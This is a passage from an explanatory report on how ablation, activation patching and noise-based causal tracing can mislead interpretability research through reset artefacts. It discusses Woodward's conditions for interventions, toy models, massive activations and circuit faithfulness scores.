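# Reset interventions as confounds in tests of causal organisation in neural networks

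## What a reset is and what it is meant to show

In a reset intervention, a researcher overwrites one internal part of a neural network with a chosen value, lets the rest of the network compute as usual, and records how the output changes. The new value may be zero, an average, a starting state, or the value that the same part took on another input. Researchers use these interventions to find out how a trained network is organised: which parts carry out a task, and which parts depend on which. However, some of the change in the output may come from losing what the part normally supplies and some from the overwriting itself, and a single measurement cannot separate the two effects.

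This report uses "reset" for what researchers variously call ablation, knockout, patching, lesioning, clamping or state clearing. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) also lists "causal tracing" and "interchange interventions" as names for patching. A *component* is any part that a researcher can overwrite separately: a neuron, an attention head, the output of a layer, a direction in the space of internal values, or a stored state.

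### A network as a causal model

A network gets from input to output by way of many intermediate values, or *activations*. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, writes a small network as three equations:

$$A = r(X), \qquad B = s(A), \qquad Y = t(B)$$

$X$ is the input, $A$ and $B$ are the activations of two hidden layers, and $Y$ is the output. The computations $r$, $s$ and $t$ map $X$ to $A$, $A$ to $B$, and $B$ to $Y$, respectively. The input fully determines $A$, $B$ and $Y$.

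Equations like these make up a *structural causal model*, a format closely associated with the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Each variable has an equation that computes it from its direct causes. An intervention, written $do(Z = z')$ in Pearl's notation, replaces the equation for $Z$ with the constant $z'$ and leaves every other equation unchanged. A reset is an intervention of this kind, so resetting $A$ to $a'$ in the small network, or $do(A = a')$, makes the output $t(s(a'))$ whatever the input.

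Setting a value is different from observing it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* illustrates this with a barometer. A low reading is good evidence of a storm because air pressure causes both, but pushing the needle down by hand doesn't affect the weather. Similarly, a researcher may be able to read a name from a layer's activations even though no later layer uses it. A reset can in principle show whether a later layer uses the name, which observation alone cannot.

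Interpretability researchers are also better placed than most experimenters. A doctor cannot both treat and not treat the same patient on the same day, whereas anyone with a copy of a network can run it twice on the same sentence, once with the edit and once without. The effect for that sentence is then a subtraction:

$$E(x) = Y(x) - Y_{do(Z=z')}(x)$$

The result depends on the component $Z$, the value $z'$ and the input $x$. When causes do not simply add up, the effect of changing one depends on the values of the others. This is why the encyclopedia entry describes every causal effect relative to stated background circumstances, which the input sets in a network.

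### The parts of a transformer

Most of the experiments concern transformers, the type of network behind current language models. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a long list of numbers for each one, its *residual stream*. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the stream as a communication channel. Each layer reads from it, computes something and adds the result back, so at any depth the stream is the sum of the token's original vector and everything earlier layers added.

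Two kinds of layer write to each token's stream. An attention layer consists of several *heads* running in parallel, each of which moves information from one token's stream to another's. Some of a head's weights determine how much it takes from each token (its attention pattern), and others determine what it copies and in what form. An MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer applies a nonlinear transformation to each token's stream separately. After the last layer, a final matrix converts the stream at the last token into a score, or *logit*, for every token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities.

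Heads add their outputs together, so removing one head removes a term from a sum. With *layer normalisation*, it also changes the scale of the remaining terms. Before a layer reads the stream, the network rescales it to a standard size by a factor that depends on the whole sum. When a reset takes away one large term, all the others therefore usually reach the next layer slightly enlarged. Elhage and colleagues leave normalisation out of their analysis because, up to this variable scaling, one can merge it into the neighbouring weights. That is reasonable for interpreting weights, but the variable scaling matters for a reset.

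### Ablation and patching on one task

The standard worked example comes from *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), a study of how GPT-2 small, a language model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each, performs *indirect object identification*. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". To get this right, it is enough to find the names, drop the one that appears twice and output the other. The test sentences came from 15 templates filled with random names, places and objects.

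Their main measure was the *logit difference*, which in this example is the logit for "Mary" minus the logit for "John". It averaged 3.56 over 100,000 sentences, and the right name had the higher logit in 99.3% of them. A difference of 3.56 makes "Mary" about 35 times as probable as "John". The average probability of the right name was only 49%, because every other word in the vocabulary also gets some probability. The logit difference leaves those other words out, and it cancels anything that raises both names' logits equally.

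The logit difference suits a network whose components add their contributions together. According to *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024), most patching effects are linear and additive in logits, while probabilities exaggerate effects near a threshold and suppress them elsewhere. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) recommends the logit difference partly because it can detect components that make the correct answer less likely.

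An *ablation* is a reset meant to remove a component's contribution. For one attention head it goes like this:

1. Run the model on the sentence and record the logit difference.
2. Run it again on the same sentence. When the computation reaches the chosen head, throw away the head's output and write in a replacement: zeros, the head's average output over some reference sentences, or its output on an unrelated sentence.
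3. Let all later layers compute from the altered stream, and record the logit difference again. The drop is the head's measured effect.

Wang and colleagues computed their averages over sentences with the same grammar but three different names. No name repeats within a sentence, so the averages keep the grammatical information but lose the information needed for the task.

Ablating an attention head means replacing its output with another value, because later layers still receive a sum that includes a term for that head. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) accordingly treats zero, mean, resampled and noised values as different sources for the same substitution. Some authors instead treat ablation as different in kind from patching. In the survey *Attention Heads of Large Language Models* (2024), patching modifies an activation while ablation "physically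 removes the component entirely". But deleting a head has the same effect as setting its output to zero, which is also a replacement value. Much of the difficulty with resets arises because a researcher cannot remove an activation without substituting some value for it.

*Activation patching* copies a component's value from a run on one input into a run on another. *PatchLens* (2026), an account for non-experts, describes it as three passes through the model. In this task, the first pass (the *clean run*) uses the sentence about Mary and John. The second (the *corrupted run*) uses a sentence in which the behaviour cannot occur, such as "When Alice and Tom went to the store, Kevin gave a drink to". The third repeats one of these runs with a single component's value copied from the other.

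Researchers often report the result as a fraction. If $g$ is the logit difference, Asiaee's version for a clean value copied into the corrupted run is

$$\Delta = \frac{g_{patch} - g_{corr}}{g_{clean} - g_{corr}}$$

with results below 0 or above 1 cut off at those limits. Suppose, to make up some numbers, that the difference is 3.5 in the clean run, 0.5 in the corrupted run and 2.0 after patching. Then $\Delta = 1.5/3.0$, and the component restores half of the behaviour.

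Copying a clean value into the corrupted run tests whether the component is sufficient to restore the behaviour, while copying a corrupted value into the clean run tests whether it is necessary to maintain it. *How to use and interpret activation patching* stresses that the two tests are not symmetric. In a toy case from Wang and colleagues, a model has two identical circuits, either of which is enough to produce the answer. Corrupting one in a clean run changes nothing because the other still works, but restoring one in a corrupted run fully recovers the answer. If the model needed both circuits, corrupting one would break the answer and restoring only one would not recover it.

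On the real task, Wang and colleagues used a refinement called *path patching*, which replaces a head's output only along selected routes. They patched the routes from each head to the logits that pass through no other head, using values from the three-name sentences. Only a few heads in the last layers had a large effect. Patching heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 (layer, then head, counting from zero) sharply reduced the logit difference, and patching 10.7 and 11.10 increased it. They named the first three Name Mover Heads and proposed that these heads copy the right name to the end of the sentence.

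### The inference from a reset to a role

What licenses the step from "overwriting head 9.9 lowers the logit difference" to "head 9.9 moves the name"? Authors rarely spell the argument out. *Agentic Large Language Models* holds that patching lets researchers make "definitive causal claims", and *PatchLens* reads an unchanged output as a sign that the relevant information sat elsewhere. With its assumptions on the table, the argument runs:

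- **Premise 1.** The reset removes what the component normally supplies and adds nothing.
- **Premise 2.** The other components go on working as they normally do.
- **Premise 3.** The change reaches the output by routes that ordinary inputs use.
- **Conclusion.** The component plays the corresponding role in the network's *normal organisation*, meaning the dependencies among components that operate on ordinary inputs when nobody intervenes.

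The experimenter observes a *diagnostic effect*, which is any change in the output under a reset, whatever its source. The premises make this effect evidence about normal organisation, but each can fail. Premise 1 fails if the replacement value introduces an effect of its own. Premise 2 fails if later components compensate for the loss within the same run, which researchers call self-repair. Premise 3 fails if the reset activates a dormant pathway, a route that ordinary inputs never activate. A *reset artefact* is the part of a diagnostic effect that comes from the reset itself rather than from losing the component's usual contribution.

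An artefact can make an unused component look essential, and self-repair can hide the contribution of a component that the network does use. *PatchLens*'s interpretation of an unchanged output is therefore no safer than the usual interpretation of a changed one.

Wang and colleagues supported their case for the Name Mover Heads with two checks besides patching. They checked where the heads take their information from and found that, on average, 0.59 of the attention went to the correct name. They also multiplied the residual stream at a name token by the weights that determine what a head writes, and looked at which tokens the result favoured. For all three heads, the original name was among the top five tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. These checks make the conclusion about the heads much stronger, because they don't overwrite anything in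 a running model and so can't produce a reset artefact.

### Surgical edits and fat hands

Philosophers of causation have worked out in some detail what an intervention must be like before it can support a causal conclusion. The best-known conditions come from the philosopher James Woodward. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a version with four parts. For an intervention on $Z$ that is to test whether $Z$ causes $Y$:

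1. The intervention alone determines $Z$, cutting it off from its usual causes.
2. The intervention does not affect $Y$ by a route that bypasses $Z$.
3. Nothing that causes the intervention also affects $Y$ by a route that bypasses $Z$.
4. The intervention leaves the other causes of $Y$ at their old values, except those that lie on the path from $Z$ to $Y$.

A placebo effect breaks the second condition. Patients who take a pill recover because someone is treating them, but the experimenter attributes their recovery to the drug. In *The Similarity of Causal Inference in Experimental and Non-Experimental Studies*, Scheines calls such interventions *fat-hand* interventions (others write "fat-handed") because they change something besides their target. He distinguishes interventions that also disturb another measurable cause of the outcome, where the experimenter can correct for that cause in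 the analysis, from those that act on the outcome directly, where the experimenter can't draw the inference.

In *Constitutive relevance, mutual manipulability, and fat-handedness*, Baumgartner and Gebharter discuss the Mimosa, a plant that folds its leaves when touched. The folding consists of what the plant's cells do, so nobody can act on the folding without also acting on the cells. Changing a prompt to study a network has a similar drawback, because it can alter almost every activation at once.

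A software edit seems to meet the conditions for a clean intervention better than almost any experiment in other sciences. The code writes $z'$ into one location, which fully satisfies the first condition. It writes nowhere else, so the edit can affect the output only through $Z$. Both runs use the same sentence, so differences between sentences cannot be mistaken for an effect of the edit. Earlier and parallel components keep exactly the same values.

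One objection is that some resets still fail the test. *Woodward Interventionism*, an unsigned project page on methods for validating claims about network mechanisms, argues that zeroing a component may not be surgical, because an unnatural value can trigger nonlinear reactions in layer normalisation and softmax that amount to a confounding path. The worry is sound, but calling these reactions a confounding path seems slightly wrong. They are downstream effects of setting $Z = 0$, and Woodward's conditions allow an intervention to have effects through its target.

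The conditions become harder to meet when $Z$ is the information about which name to output rather than the vector that this head writes. Researchers care about the information but edit the vector, which also has a length that affects normalisation and perhaps a constant part that later layers depend on. An edit that is surgical on the vector can therefore be a fat-handed intervention on the information, because it may change these other properties too.

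Total cholesterol is a close parallel from the philosophical literature. As *well defined interventions and causal variable choice* points out, the same total can consist of low HDL and high LDL or of medium amounts of both. HDL protects against heart disease and LDL promotes it, so the instruction "set total cholesterol to this level" is ambiguous, even in an experiment free of confounding and random error.

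GPT-2 small contains a real case of such bundling. A group that Wang and colleagues call S-Inhibition Heads steers the attention of the Name Mover Heads away from the repeated name. The output of the S-Inhibition Heads carries two signals, one for which name is repeated and one for where it first appeared. Overwriting the whole output replaces both signals, so the resulting drop cannot show which replacement caused it.

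To separate the position signal from the name signal, the researchers designed sentences that changed one and kept the other. They then used values from these sentences to patch an earlier set of heads, which feed the S-Inhibition Heads. Values from sentences with an altered position signal caused a drop at least 88% as large as patching the S-Inhibition Heads themselves. Values from sentences with a different name in the same position caused a drop less than 8% as large. This suggests that the earlier heads mainly supply position, which zeroing them could not have shown.

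The other way for a clean edit to mislead is to give the component a value that it never takes. Take a toy model with two components, $W$ and $Z$, and the output

$$Y = W - 3\max(0,\ 2 - Z)$$

Suppose that $Z$ lies between 3 and 5 on every ordinary input. The second term is then always zero, so $Y$ equals $W$. On an input with $W = 3.5$, the output is 3.5, and setting $Z$ to 3, 4 or 5 doesn't change it. Setting $Z$ to 0 changes the output to $3.5 - 6 = -2.5$. If $Y$ is a logit difference, the answer has flipped from Mary to John. The edit meets all four of Woodward's conditions, and $Z$ looks like one of the most important parts of the model.

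Network components have a *natural distribution*, the range and combinations of internal values that ordinary inputs produce, but the software lets an experimenter set values outside it. *Identifying a Circuit for Verb Conjugation in GPT-2* (2025) prefers resampled values to zeros and averages for this reason.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes interventions that merely set a variable in the equations from those that must also be possible in some further sense. This further sense requires only a coherent description of the change and a well-founded way to work out what would follow. Turning a raven into a kitten fails because nobody has a clear idea of what that would involve. Writing 0 into $Z$ passes easily, since the program computes what follows. The stricter notion therefore does not rule such values out, and the experimenter has to check separately whether ordinary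 inputs ever set $Z$ to 0.

### What a component can do and what it does

In the toy model, the reset proves that $Z$ can affect the output, but $Z$ does not affect the output on ordinary inputs. These two claims are easy to confuse because "$Z$ causes the output" could mean either that $Z$ can affect it or that $Z$ does so on ordinary inputs.

Woodward's definition of a direct cause is closer to a claim about capacity than to one about normal organisation. As Baumgartner and Gebharter quote it, $X$ is a direct cause of $Y$ if there is a possible intervention on $X$ that will change $Y$ while the other variables in the model stay fixed. One such intervention is enough, and it may set $X$ to any value. A claim about normal organisation is more demanding because it concerns the values that a component has when the network processes ordinary inputs, together with the values that the other components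 have on those same inputs.

A reset artefact is therefore a real causal effect. The toy model does contain a route from $Z$ to $Y$, and knowing about it would help someone control the model or understand how it might break. Reporting the effect is a mistake only when it is presented as how the model ordinarily gets its answer.

For the same reason, an effect means little unless we know the range of inputs and resets over which it was measured. Asiaee defines a score as an average over stated distributions of inputs and interventions. In one kind of test, the experimenter swaps each of several internal coordinates, with some fixed probability, for its value from another run. A probability of 0.1 tests an explanation under mild disturbance, and 0.5 tests it under much more severe disturbance. A good score at 0.1 does not guarantee a good score at 0.5, and neither score alone describes the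 undisturbed network.

A single experiment on the Name Mover Heads can lead to both claims. When Wang and colleagues knocked out all three heads at once, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads took over the job of writing the name. The researchers called the eight strongest of these Backup Name Mover Heads. The knockout shows that these heads can supply the answer. On the researchers' account they do not normally do so, but four of the eight closely resembled Name Mover Heads even before the knockout, so for those four the difference between capacity and use may be one of degree. Treating the 5% figure as a measure of use would be the opposite mistake, since it would imply that the three Name Mover Heads do almost nothing on sentences where path patching finds their direct contributions to be among the largest in the model.

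## The value a component is reset to

Premise 1 is that a reset removes what a component normally supplies and adds nothing. Whether this is true depends heavily on the replacement value. In some language models, setting four numbers to zero ruins the output, but setting them to their averages has almost no effect.

### Formulas for the common resets

Write $M(x)$ for a model's output on input $x$ and $A(x)$ for the value of component $A$ on that input. $M_A(x, a)$ is the output when the experimenter writes $a$ into the component and everything else computes as usual. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, use this notation to compare the usual choices:

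| Reset | Value written into the component |
|---|---|
| Zero | $0$ |
| Mean | $\mu = \mathbb{E}[A(X')]$ |
| Resampled | $A(X')$ |
| Gaussian noise | $A(x) + Z$, with $Z \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \nu^2)$ |
| Optimised | $a^* = \arg\min_a \mathbb{E}\,[L(M_A(X, a), M(X))]$ |

Here $X'$ is a reference input drawn independently of $x$, and $L$ measures how far the altered output lies from the model's normal output.

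A component's value can be split into its average and a variable part, $A(x) = \mu + (A(x) - \mu)$, to show what each reset removes. The average is the same for every input, so all the information the component carries about $x$ is in the variable part.

A zero reset removes both parts. Later layers then receive a value that ordinary inputs may never produce, which can have effects of its own.

A mean reset removes only the part of a component's value that varies across inputs, but it can set the component to a value that no input produces. Suppose a component is always either +1 or −1, with equal frequency, and the network multiplies its answer by the square of this component. The square is always 1, so the component makes no difference on ordinary inputs, but resetting it to its mean of 0 makes the answer 0. The result also depends on the inputs used to compute the mean. Averages over general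 web text would lose the task's grammar, which Wang and colleagues' three-name sentences preserve.

Resampling replaces the variable part of a component's value with the variable part from another input. The component then has a value that it actually takes on that other input, although the combination with the values around it may be unnatural.

Gaussian noise adds a random disturbance to the original value. Researchers commonly set the noise's standard deviation $\nu$ to three times that of the component's normal variation, so the noise has nine times the variance of the signal. But when a vector has hundreds of coordinates, independent noise largely averages out and a good decoder could often still identify the original, so the noise mostly stops the network from using the information rather than removing it.

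The optimised reset removes the variable part and writes in whichever constant keeps the output closest to normal, on average over the task.

These resets also move the component by different amounts. For a single number with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, the average squared shift is $\mu^2 + \sigma^2$ for zero, $\sigma^2$ for the mean, $2\sigma^2$ for resampling and $9\sigma^2$ for noise with the usual standard deviation of $3\sigma$. A component with a large mean and little variation therefore moves far under a zero reset but barely moves under a mean reset.

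Li and Janson call a reset *total* if the replacement is statistically independent of the input. Zero, mean, resampled and optimised resets are all total. Adding noise is only a partial reset, because the new value is a sum that still includes $A(x)$. A counterfactual reset takes the value from a matched input, such as the same sentence with different names. It is also partial, because the matched input shares most of its words with the original.

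### A component that never varies

Take a network that computes

$$y = 2x + 3(b - 10)$$

where $x$ is +1 or −1, equally often, and $b$ is 10 on every input. The network answers by the sign of $y$.

| Reset of $b$ | $y$ when $x = +1$ | $y$ when $x = -1$ | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | −2 | 100% |
| Zero | −28 | −32 | 50% |
| Mean, resampled or optimised | 2 | −2 | 100% |
| Noise with standard deviation 1 | $2 + 3Z$ | $-2 + 3Z$ | about 75% |

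The value of $b$ is 10 on every input, so it carries no information about $x$. Yet with $b$ set to zero, the network always answers "negative" and is right half the time, which would usually be taken to show that $b$ is necessary for the task. The mean, resampled and optimised resets all leave $b$ at 10, so they change nothing. Noise scaled to $b$'s own variation would also change nothing, because that variation is zero.

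The zero reset is still informative, because $b$ supplies something the network needs. The rest of the network subtracts 10 from whatever it receives, and all the answers are right only if $b$ lies between about 9.33 and 10.67. An engineer who deleted $b$ to save memory, and adjusted nothing else, would break the network, as the zero reset correctly predicts. A mean reset could never reveal this, because it gives the same null result whether or not the network depends on a constant.

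Resetting $b$ to zero shows that this network, with its other parts unchanged, depends on $b$ being nonzero. Resetting $b$ to its mean shows that variation in $b$ does not help the network distinguish positive from negative inputs. Neither result supports the claim that $b$ computes the answer, though a reader might well take "necessary for the task" to mean that.

The effect of resetting a component to zero can also depend on notation. If we define $b' = b - 10$, the same network becomes $y = 2x + 3b'$. Every input gives the same output as before, but $b'$ is always 0, so zeroing it does nothing, whereas zeroing $b$ severely disrupted the output. In a real network the zero point is sometimes less arbitrary, since zeroing an attention head's output is equivalent to pruning the head. Zero is therefore the right value for questions about pruning, but its use needs to be justified for questions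 about which information a model uses.

### Massive activations

Large language models contain components similar to $b$. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, found that a few internal values are thousands of times larger than the rest. In LLaMA2-7B, a short sentence produces about 40,000 values at a middle layer. At most four of them are massive, and they always occur at the same two coordinates, on the first token and on the first full stop or line break. The largest averages 2,557 with a standard deviation of 141, while the median value is about 0.2.

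The researchers ran the model up to the layer where these values first appear, overwrote them once and let the computation continue. They measured perplexity, a standard score for next-word prediction (lower is better), and accuracy on five question-answering and reasoning tests.

| Reset of the massive activations | LLaMA2-7B perplexity | LLaMA2-7B accuracy | LLaMA2-13B perplexity | LLaMA2-13B accuracy |
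|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.47 | 68.95% | 4.88 | 71.94% |
| Zero | infinite | 36.75% | 5,729 | 37.50% |
| Mean | 5.47 | 68.94% | 4.88 | 71.92% |

The perplexities are for WikiText, a set of Wikipedia articles. Sun, Chen and colleagues concluded that massive activations work as fixed but important biases, meaning constants that a network adds whatever the input. As a control, they zeroed an equal number of median-sized values, which did no harm. But this changed each value by only about 0.2, while zeroing the massive activations changed each by hundreds or thousands. The control therefore cannot show whether any change that large would have been as destructive.

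Researchers now understand fairly well why the values are so constant. In these models each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so the first token attends only to itself and the attention layers process it the same way in every text. Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, placed every vocabulary item in first position in seven models, and more than 98% of the items developed massive activations there. One or two early blocks write the huge values into the residual stream, and a few late blocks cancel them by writing values of similar size and opposite sign. The late blocks act roughly like the $-10$ in the toy network, but their output also depends on their input, which a reset also changes.

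In between, the large values act through the normalisation before each block, which rescales a token's vector $h$ to

$$\tilde h = \sqrt{d}\,\frac{h}{\lVert h \rVert}$$

where $d$ is the number of coordinates, 4,096 in LLaMA2-7B. Take the two average massive values there, 2,557 and −1,507, and suppose for simplicity that every other coordinate has size 0.2. After normalisation the two large values become about 55 and −33, and all the others shrink to 0.004. Very different tokens thus reach the next block as almost the same vector. Now zero the two large values. The remaining coordinates rise to about 1, more than 200 times their normal strength.

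The zero reset therefore replaces a nearly constant vector with token-specific content that normalisation would otherwise have suppressed almost completely. Premise 1 clearly fails here. The collapse of LLaMA2-7B could come from losing the constant, from the amplified content or from both, and we cannot tell which from the zero reset alone.

The damage is also not universal. Owen, Roy Chowdhury and colleagues (2025), in *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs*, repeated the experiment on many more models. They computed the means on one body of text, separately for first tokens and later ones, and applied them to three others. These are some of their WikiText perplexities:

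| Model | No reset | Zero | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7B | 5.13 | 8,977 | 5.13 |
| Mistral-7B | 4.99 | 26 million | 4.99 |
| Falcon-7B | 10.89 | 109.65 | 10.89 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 6.38 | 7.09 | 6.38 |
| Falcon-2-11B | 4.91 | 5.28 | 4.91 |
| Phi-4 | 6.08 | 6.23 | 6.08 |

Resetting to the mean is harmless in every model, so the constancy generalises well across them. The damage from zeroing ranges from negligible to total. Owen and colleagues found no reliable way to predict it, though models whose massive values appear and disappear abruptly tend to be damaged more. This variation supports keeping zero resets, because a model may or may not depend on a constant component, and only the zero reset distinguishes Phi-4 from Mistral here.

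### What the constant is for

Massive activations accompany *attention sinks*, tokens that receive a large share of a head's attention regardless of their meaning. Softmax makes a head's attention weights add up to 1, so a head with nothing useful to copy must still attend to something. If it attends to a token whose contribution is always the same, it is in effect adding a constant. Sun, Chen and colleagues tested this account by training GPT-2 with explicit learnable constants in its attention layers, and massive activations no longer formed. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026), a survey, describes a similar experiment in which learnable biases moved the sink away from the first token.

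Owen and colleagues tried several remedies on GPT-2 and on a LLaMA-style model with a billion parameters, and found that explicit attention biases were ineffective in some cases.

More recent experiments test whether attention sinks depend on massive activations. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (2025) reports that no sinks formed at any depth in LLaMA3 8B when the first MLP layer's output at the beginning-of-sequence token was reset to zero, and takes this as confirmation that massive activations cause sinks. Sun, Canziani and colleagues instead trained 7-billion-parameter models from scratch with different designs. Their baseline had a largest activation of 3,818, a sink ratio (a measure of how widespread sinks are) of 46.0% and a perplexity of 10.1. Normalising each block's output as well as its input cut the largest activation to 520, but the sink ratio was still 44.7%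 and perplexity improved slightly to 9.8. Replacing normalisation with a function that squashes each coordinate separately cut the largest activation to 153 and raised the sink ratio to 61.0%, with a perplexity of 10.0.

These results are compatible if we take the zero reset to show only that sinks in the trained LLaMA3 8B depend on what that layer writes. A transformer trained differently can form sinks without massive activations and predict text just as well. *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (2026) similarly reports, for a different mechanism, that disrupting any of three parts of GPT-2 weakens, removes or relocates the sink, but that other models lack each of these parts and still have sinks. A reset can therefore show what a particular trained network depends on, but not what the task requires.

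Even within one trained network, the order of events can be hard to reconcile with a simple causal account. In *Before Attention Sinks Form*, Yang and Song (2026) ran 50 prompts through Qwen3. Sinks formed at layer 3 for 10 prompts and at layer 7 for the other 40, while the largest activation jumped abruptly at layer 6 for both groups. So by their criteria, 10 prompts had a sink before the extreme value appeared.

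Constants of this kind also complicate everyday interpretability work. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) ranks attention heads by how much ablating each one changes the probability of the correct token, to find the heads behind newly learned abilities. Many of the top-ranked heads were attention sinks. The researchers discarded any head whose attention to the first token increased for every sampled query token as the ability emerged. This makes sense if the aim is to find heads that learned to move particular information, but the researchers could not have identified which heads to discard from the ablation scores alone.

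### Deleted information and inserted disturbance

Li and Janson give the most systematic account of what a replacement value adds. They distinguish two ways a reset can hurt performance. In *deletion*, the model loses information about the input that it would have used. In *spoofing*, the replacement inserts information, which may make the model treat the input as a different one, or may conflict with the information in other components and produce internal states the model was not trained to handle.

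For example, suppose a network computes $y = x + 2c$, where $c$ normally equals $x$, and answers with the sign of $y$. Setting $c$ to its mean, 0, leaves $y = x$, so every answer is still right. Resampling $c$ gives it the wrong sign half the time. The output is then $x - 2x = -x$, and accuracy drops to 50%. Both resets delete everything $c$ conveys about the input, so the drop in accuracy under resampling comes entirely from the false information it adds.

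Li and Janson want to measure the effect of deletion alone, so they define a component's importance as the smallest loss that any total reset could cause. The optimised reset achieves this minimum by setting the component to $a^*$, the constant that causes the lowest loss. A total reset draws its replacement independently of the input, so its expected loss is an average of the losses that individual constants would cause, and this average cannot be lower than the loss from $a^*$. If a zero reset causes more loss than $a^*$, the excess cannot be due to deletion, because $a^*$ also carries no information about the input.

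To find $a^*$ in practice, they start from the mean and adjust it by gradient descent. They then compared resets on the Mary-and-John task in GPT-2 small, one attention head or MLP layer at a time:

| Reset | Optimised loss as a share of this reset's loss (median component) | Rank correlation with counterfactual resets |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 11.1% | 0.590 |
| Resampled | 17.7% | 0.828 |
| Mean | 33.0% | 0.825 |
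| Counterfactual | 88.9% | 1 |
| Optimised | 100% | 0.907 |

For the median component, resetting to zero causes nine times as much loss as resetting to the best constant, and resetting to the mean causes three times as much. If one accepts the definitions, most of what these standard ablations measure on this task is disturbance. The rank correlations matter at least as much, because researchers often use ablation to decide which components to study further, and zero resets rank the components considerably differently from counterfactual resets.

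However, how much of a drop in accuracy counts as spoofing depends heavily on the definitions. In the $b$ example the best constant is 10, so Li and Janson's measure gives $b$ no importance and counts the entire 50-point drop under zeroing as spoofing. One could equally describe that drop as the loss of a constant that the network needs. Their measure concerns information, so a reader interested in whether the network depends on a constant would want the zero reset as well.

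A component's measured importance also depends on the task inputs. If the task is a single sentence, the best constant is the component's own value on that sentence, so the loss is zero and no component appears important. With more varied inputs, one constant cannot suit them all, and measured importance can rise. An optimised reset on a narrow task therefore hides whatever a component supplies to every sentence in that task, such as the expectation that the next word is a name. Mean resets computed on the task's own sentences hide this too, but optimisation goes further because it chooses the value that minimises the loss.

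### Noise in causal tracing

The most widely copied use of noise is *causal tracing*, which Meng and colleagues introduced in 2022 to find where a language model stores facts. They gave the model the prompt "The Eiffel Tower is in" and added noise to the input embeddings of "Eiffel Tower", so that it could no longer answer "Paris" reliably. They then restored components to their clean values one at a time and measured how much of the lost probability of "Paris" came back. This is activation patching with noise in place of a second sentence. In GPT-2 XL, restoring MLP layers in the early middle of the network, at the last token of the subject, had the largest effect, and Meng and colleagues proposed that these layers recall the fact.

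In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, Fred Zhang and Neel Nanda tested how much this result depends on the noise. They built 145 pairs of factual prompts and, instead of adding noise, swapped one subject for another, such as the Eiffel Tower for the Colosseum. Restoring groups of five MLP layers produced a clear peak around layer 16 with noise, but a hardly noticeable one with swapped subjects. Across different group sizes, the peak was two to five times higher with noise.

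Some of this gap may exist because noise disrupts more than a token swap does, so the gap does not prove that the noise created the peak. Swapping the Eiffel Tower for the Colosseum keeps everything the two have in common, including that both are landmarks in European capitals, and restoring a layer can only return what the swap took away. Zhang and Nanda don't call the noise results illusory, and on some arithmetic tasks in another model, GPT-J, swapping tokens gave the sharper peak.

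Zhang and Nanda found better evidence of a reset artefact on the Mary-and-John task, using 500 sentences and corrupting only the second mention of the repeated name. With probability as the measure, swapping names identified one of the three Name Mover Heads and three of the four S-Inhibition Heads, while noise identified no Name Mover Heads and two S-Inhibition Heads. Noise also gave head 0.10 a negative effect, as though restoring it made the model worse. On clean sentences this head helps the model by attending from the second mention of a name to the first, which marks the repetition. Under noise that attention pattern largely disappeared. The head is in the first layer and reads the noised vectors directly, so Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise breaks its normal mechanism. They call the evidence tentative, but if noise were only a stronger version of the deletion that swapping names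 performs, it would be hard to explain why a helpful head appears harmful.

Li and Janson ran causal tracing on GPT-2 XL with a trained constant in place of the noise. The model normally gave the correct answer a probability of 30.6%. Noise reduced this to 12.3% and the constant to 8.7%, as one would expect if noise deletes only part of the subject. The constant also gave more sharply localised results for attention layers at the last token. Restoring layers 30 to 34 recovered 42.6% of the lost probability, whereas the highest figure under noise was 20.2%. For groups centred on layers 15 to 23, the average recovery was 1.7% with the constant and 7.0% with noise. The peak is partly a result of the method, because Li and Janson trained a separate constant for each restored component to maximise recovery. The low values elsewhere are more persuasive because they stayed low despite the same training.

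Noise therefore has no single bias that a researcher could correct for. It sharpened the results for MLP layers compared with swapped tokens, but blurred the results for attention layers compared with an optimised constant.

Researchers still use the method at its original strength. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) traces facts with noise of three standard deviations, and supports the location it finds with gradient-based attribution and by knocking out MLP layers. The gradient method involves no noise, so its agreement is useful evidence about the location, though not about the size of the effect. *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) also uses three standard deviations, averages over ten draws of the noise and limits the influence of extreme results. Averaging reduces random variation in the estimate, but does not remove a disturbance that all ten draws share.

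### Scores that depend on the reset

Replacement values matter even more when researchers reset most of a network at once, as they do when testing a *circuit*, a small set of components and connections that supposedly carries out a task. They ablate everything outside the circuit and check whether the network still performs the task. The usual score, *faithfulness*, is the percentage of the full model's logit difference that remains. Wang and colleagues' circuit for the Mary-and-John task scored 87%.

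In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) tested that circuit in several ways. They ablated either whole components or single connections between them, used either mean or resampled values, and included the circuit's components either at every token position or only at the positions Wang and colleagues had specified. Depending on the combination, the score could be above 100% or below 0%. Ablating single connections and using the specified positions best matches Wang and colleagues' hypothesis. The median score for that version was well above 100%, meaning that the circuit alone favoured the right name more strongly than the full model did.

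Resampled values gave lower scores than means, though for single connections the difference was not statistically significant. The score also rose steadily with the number of sentences that went into the mean. The arithmetic of the replacement value may explain both results. A mean over $n$ reference sentences still contains some random variation from those sentences, and the average squared shift that it causes is

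$$\sigma^2\left(1 + \frac{1}{n}\right)$$

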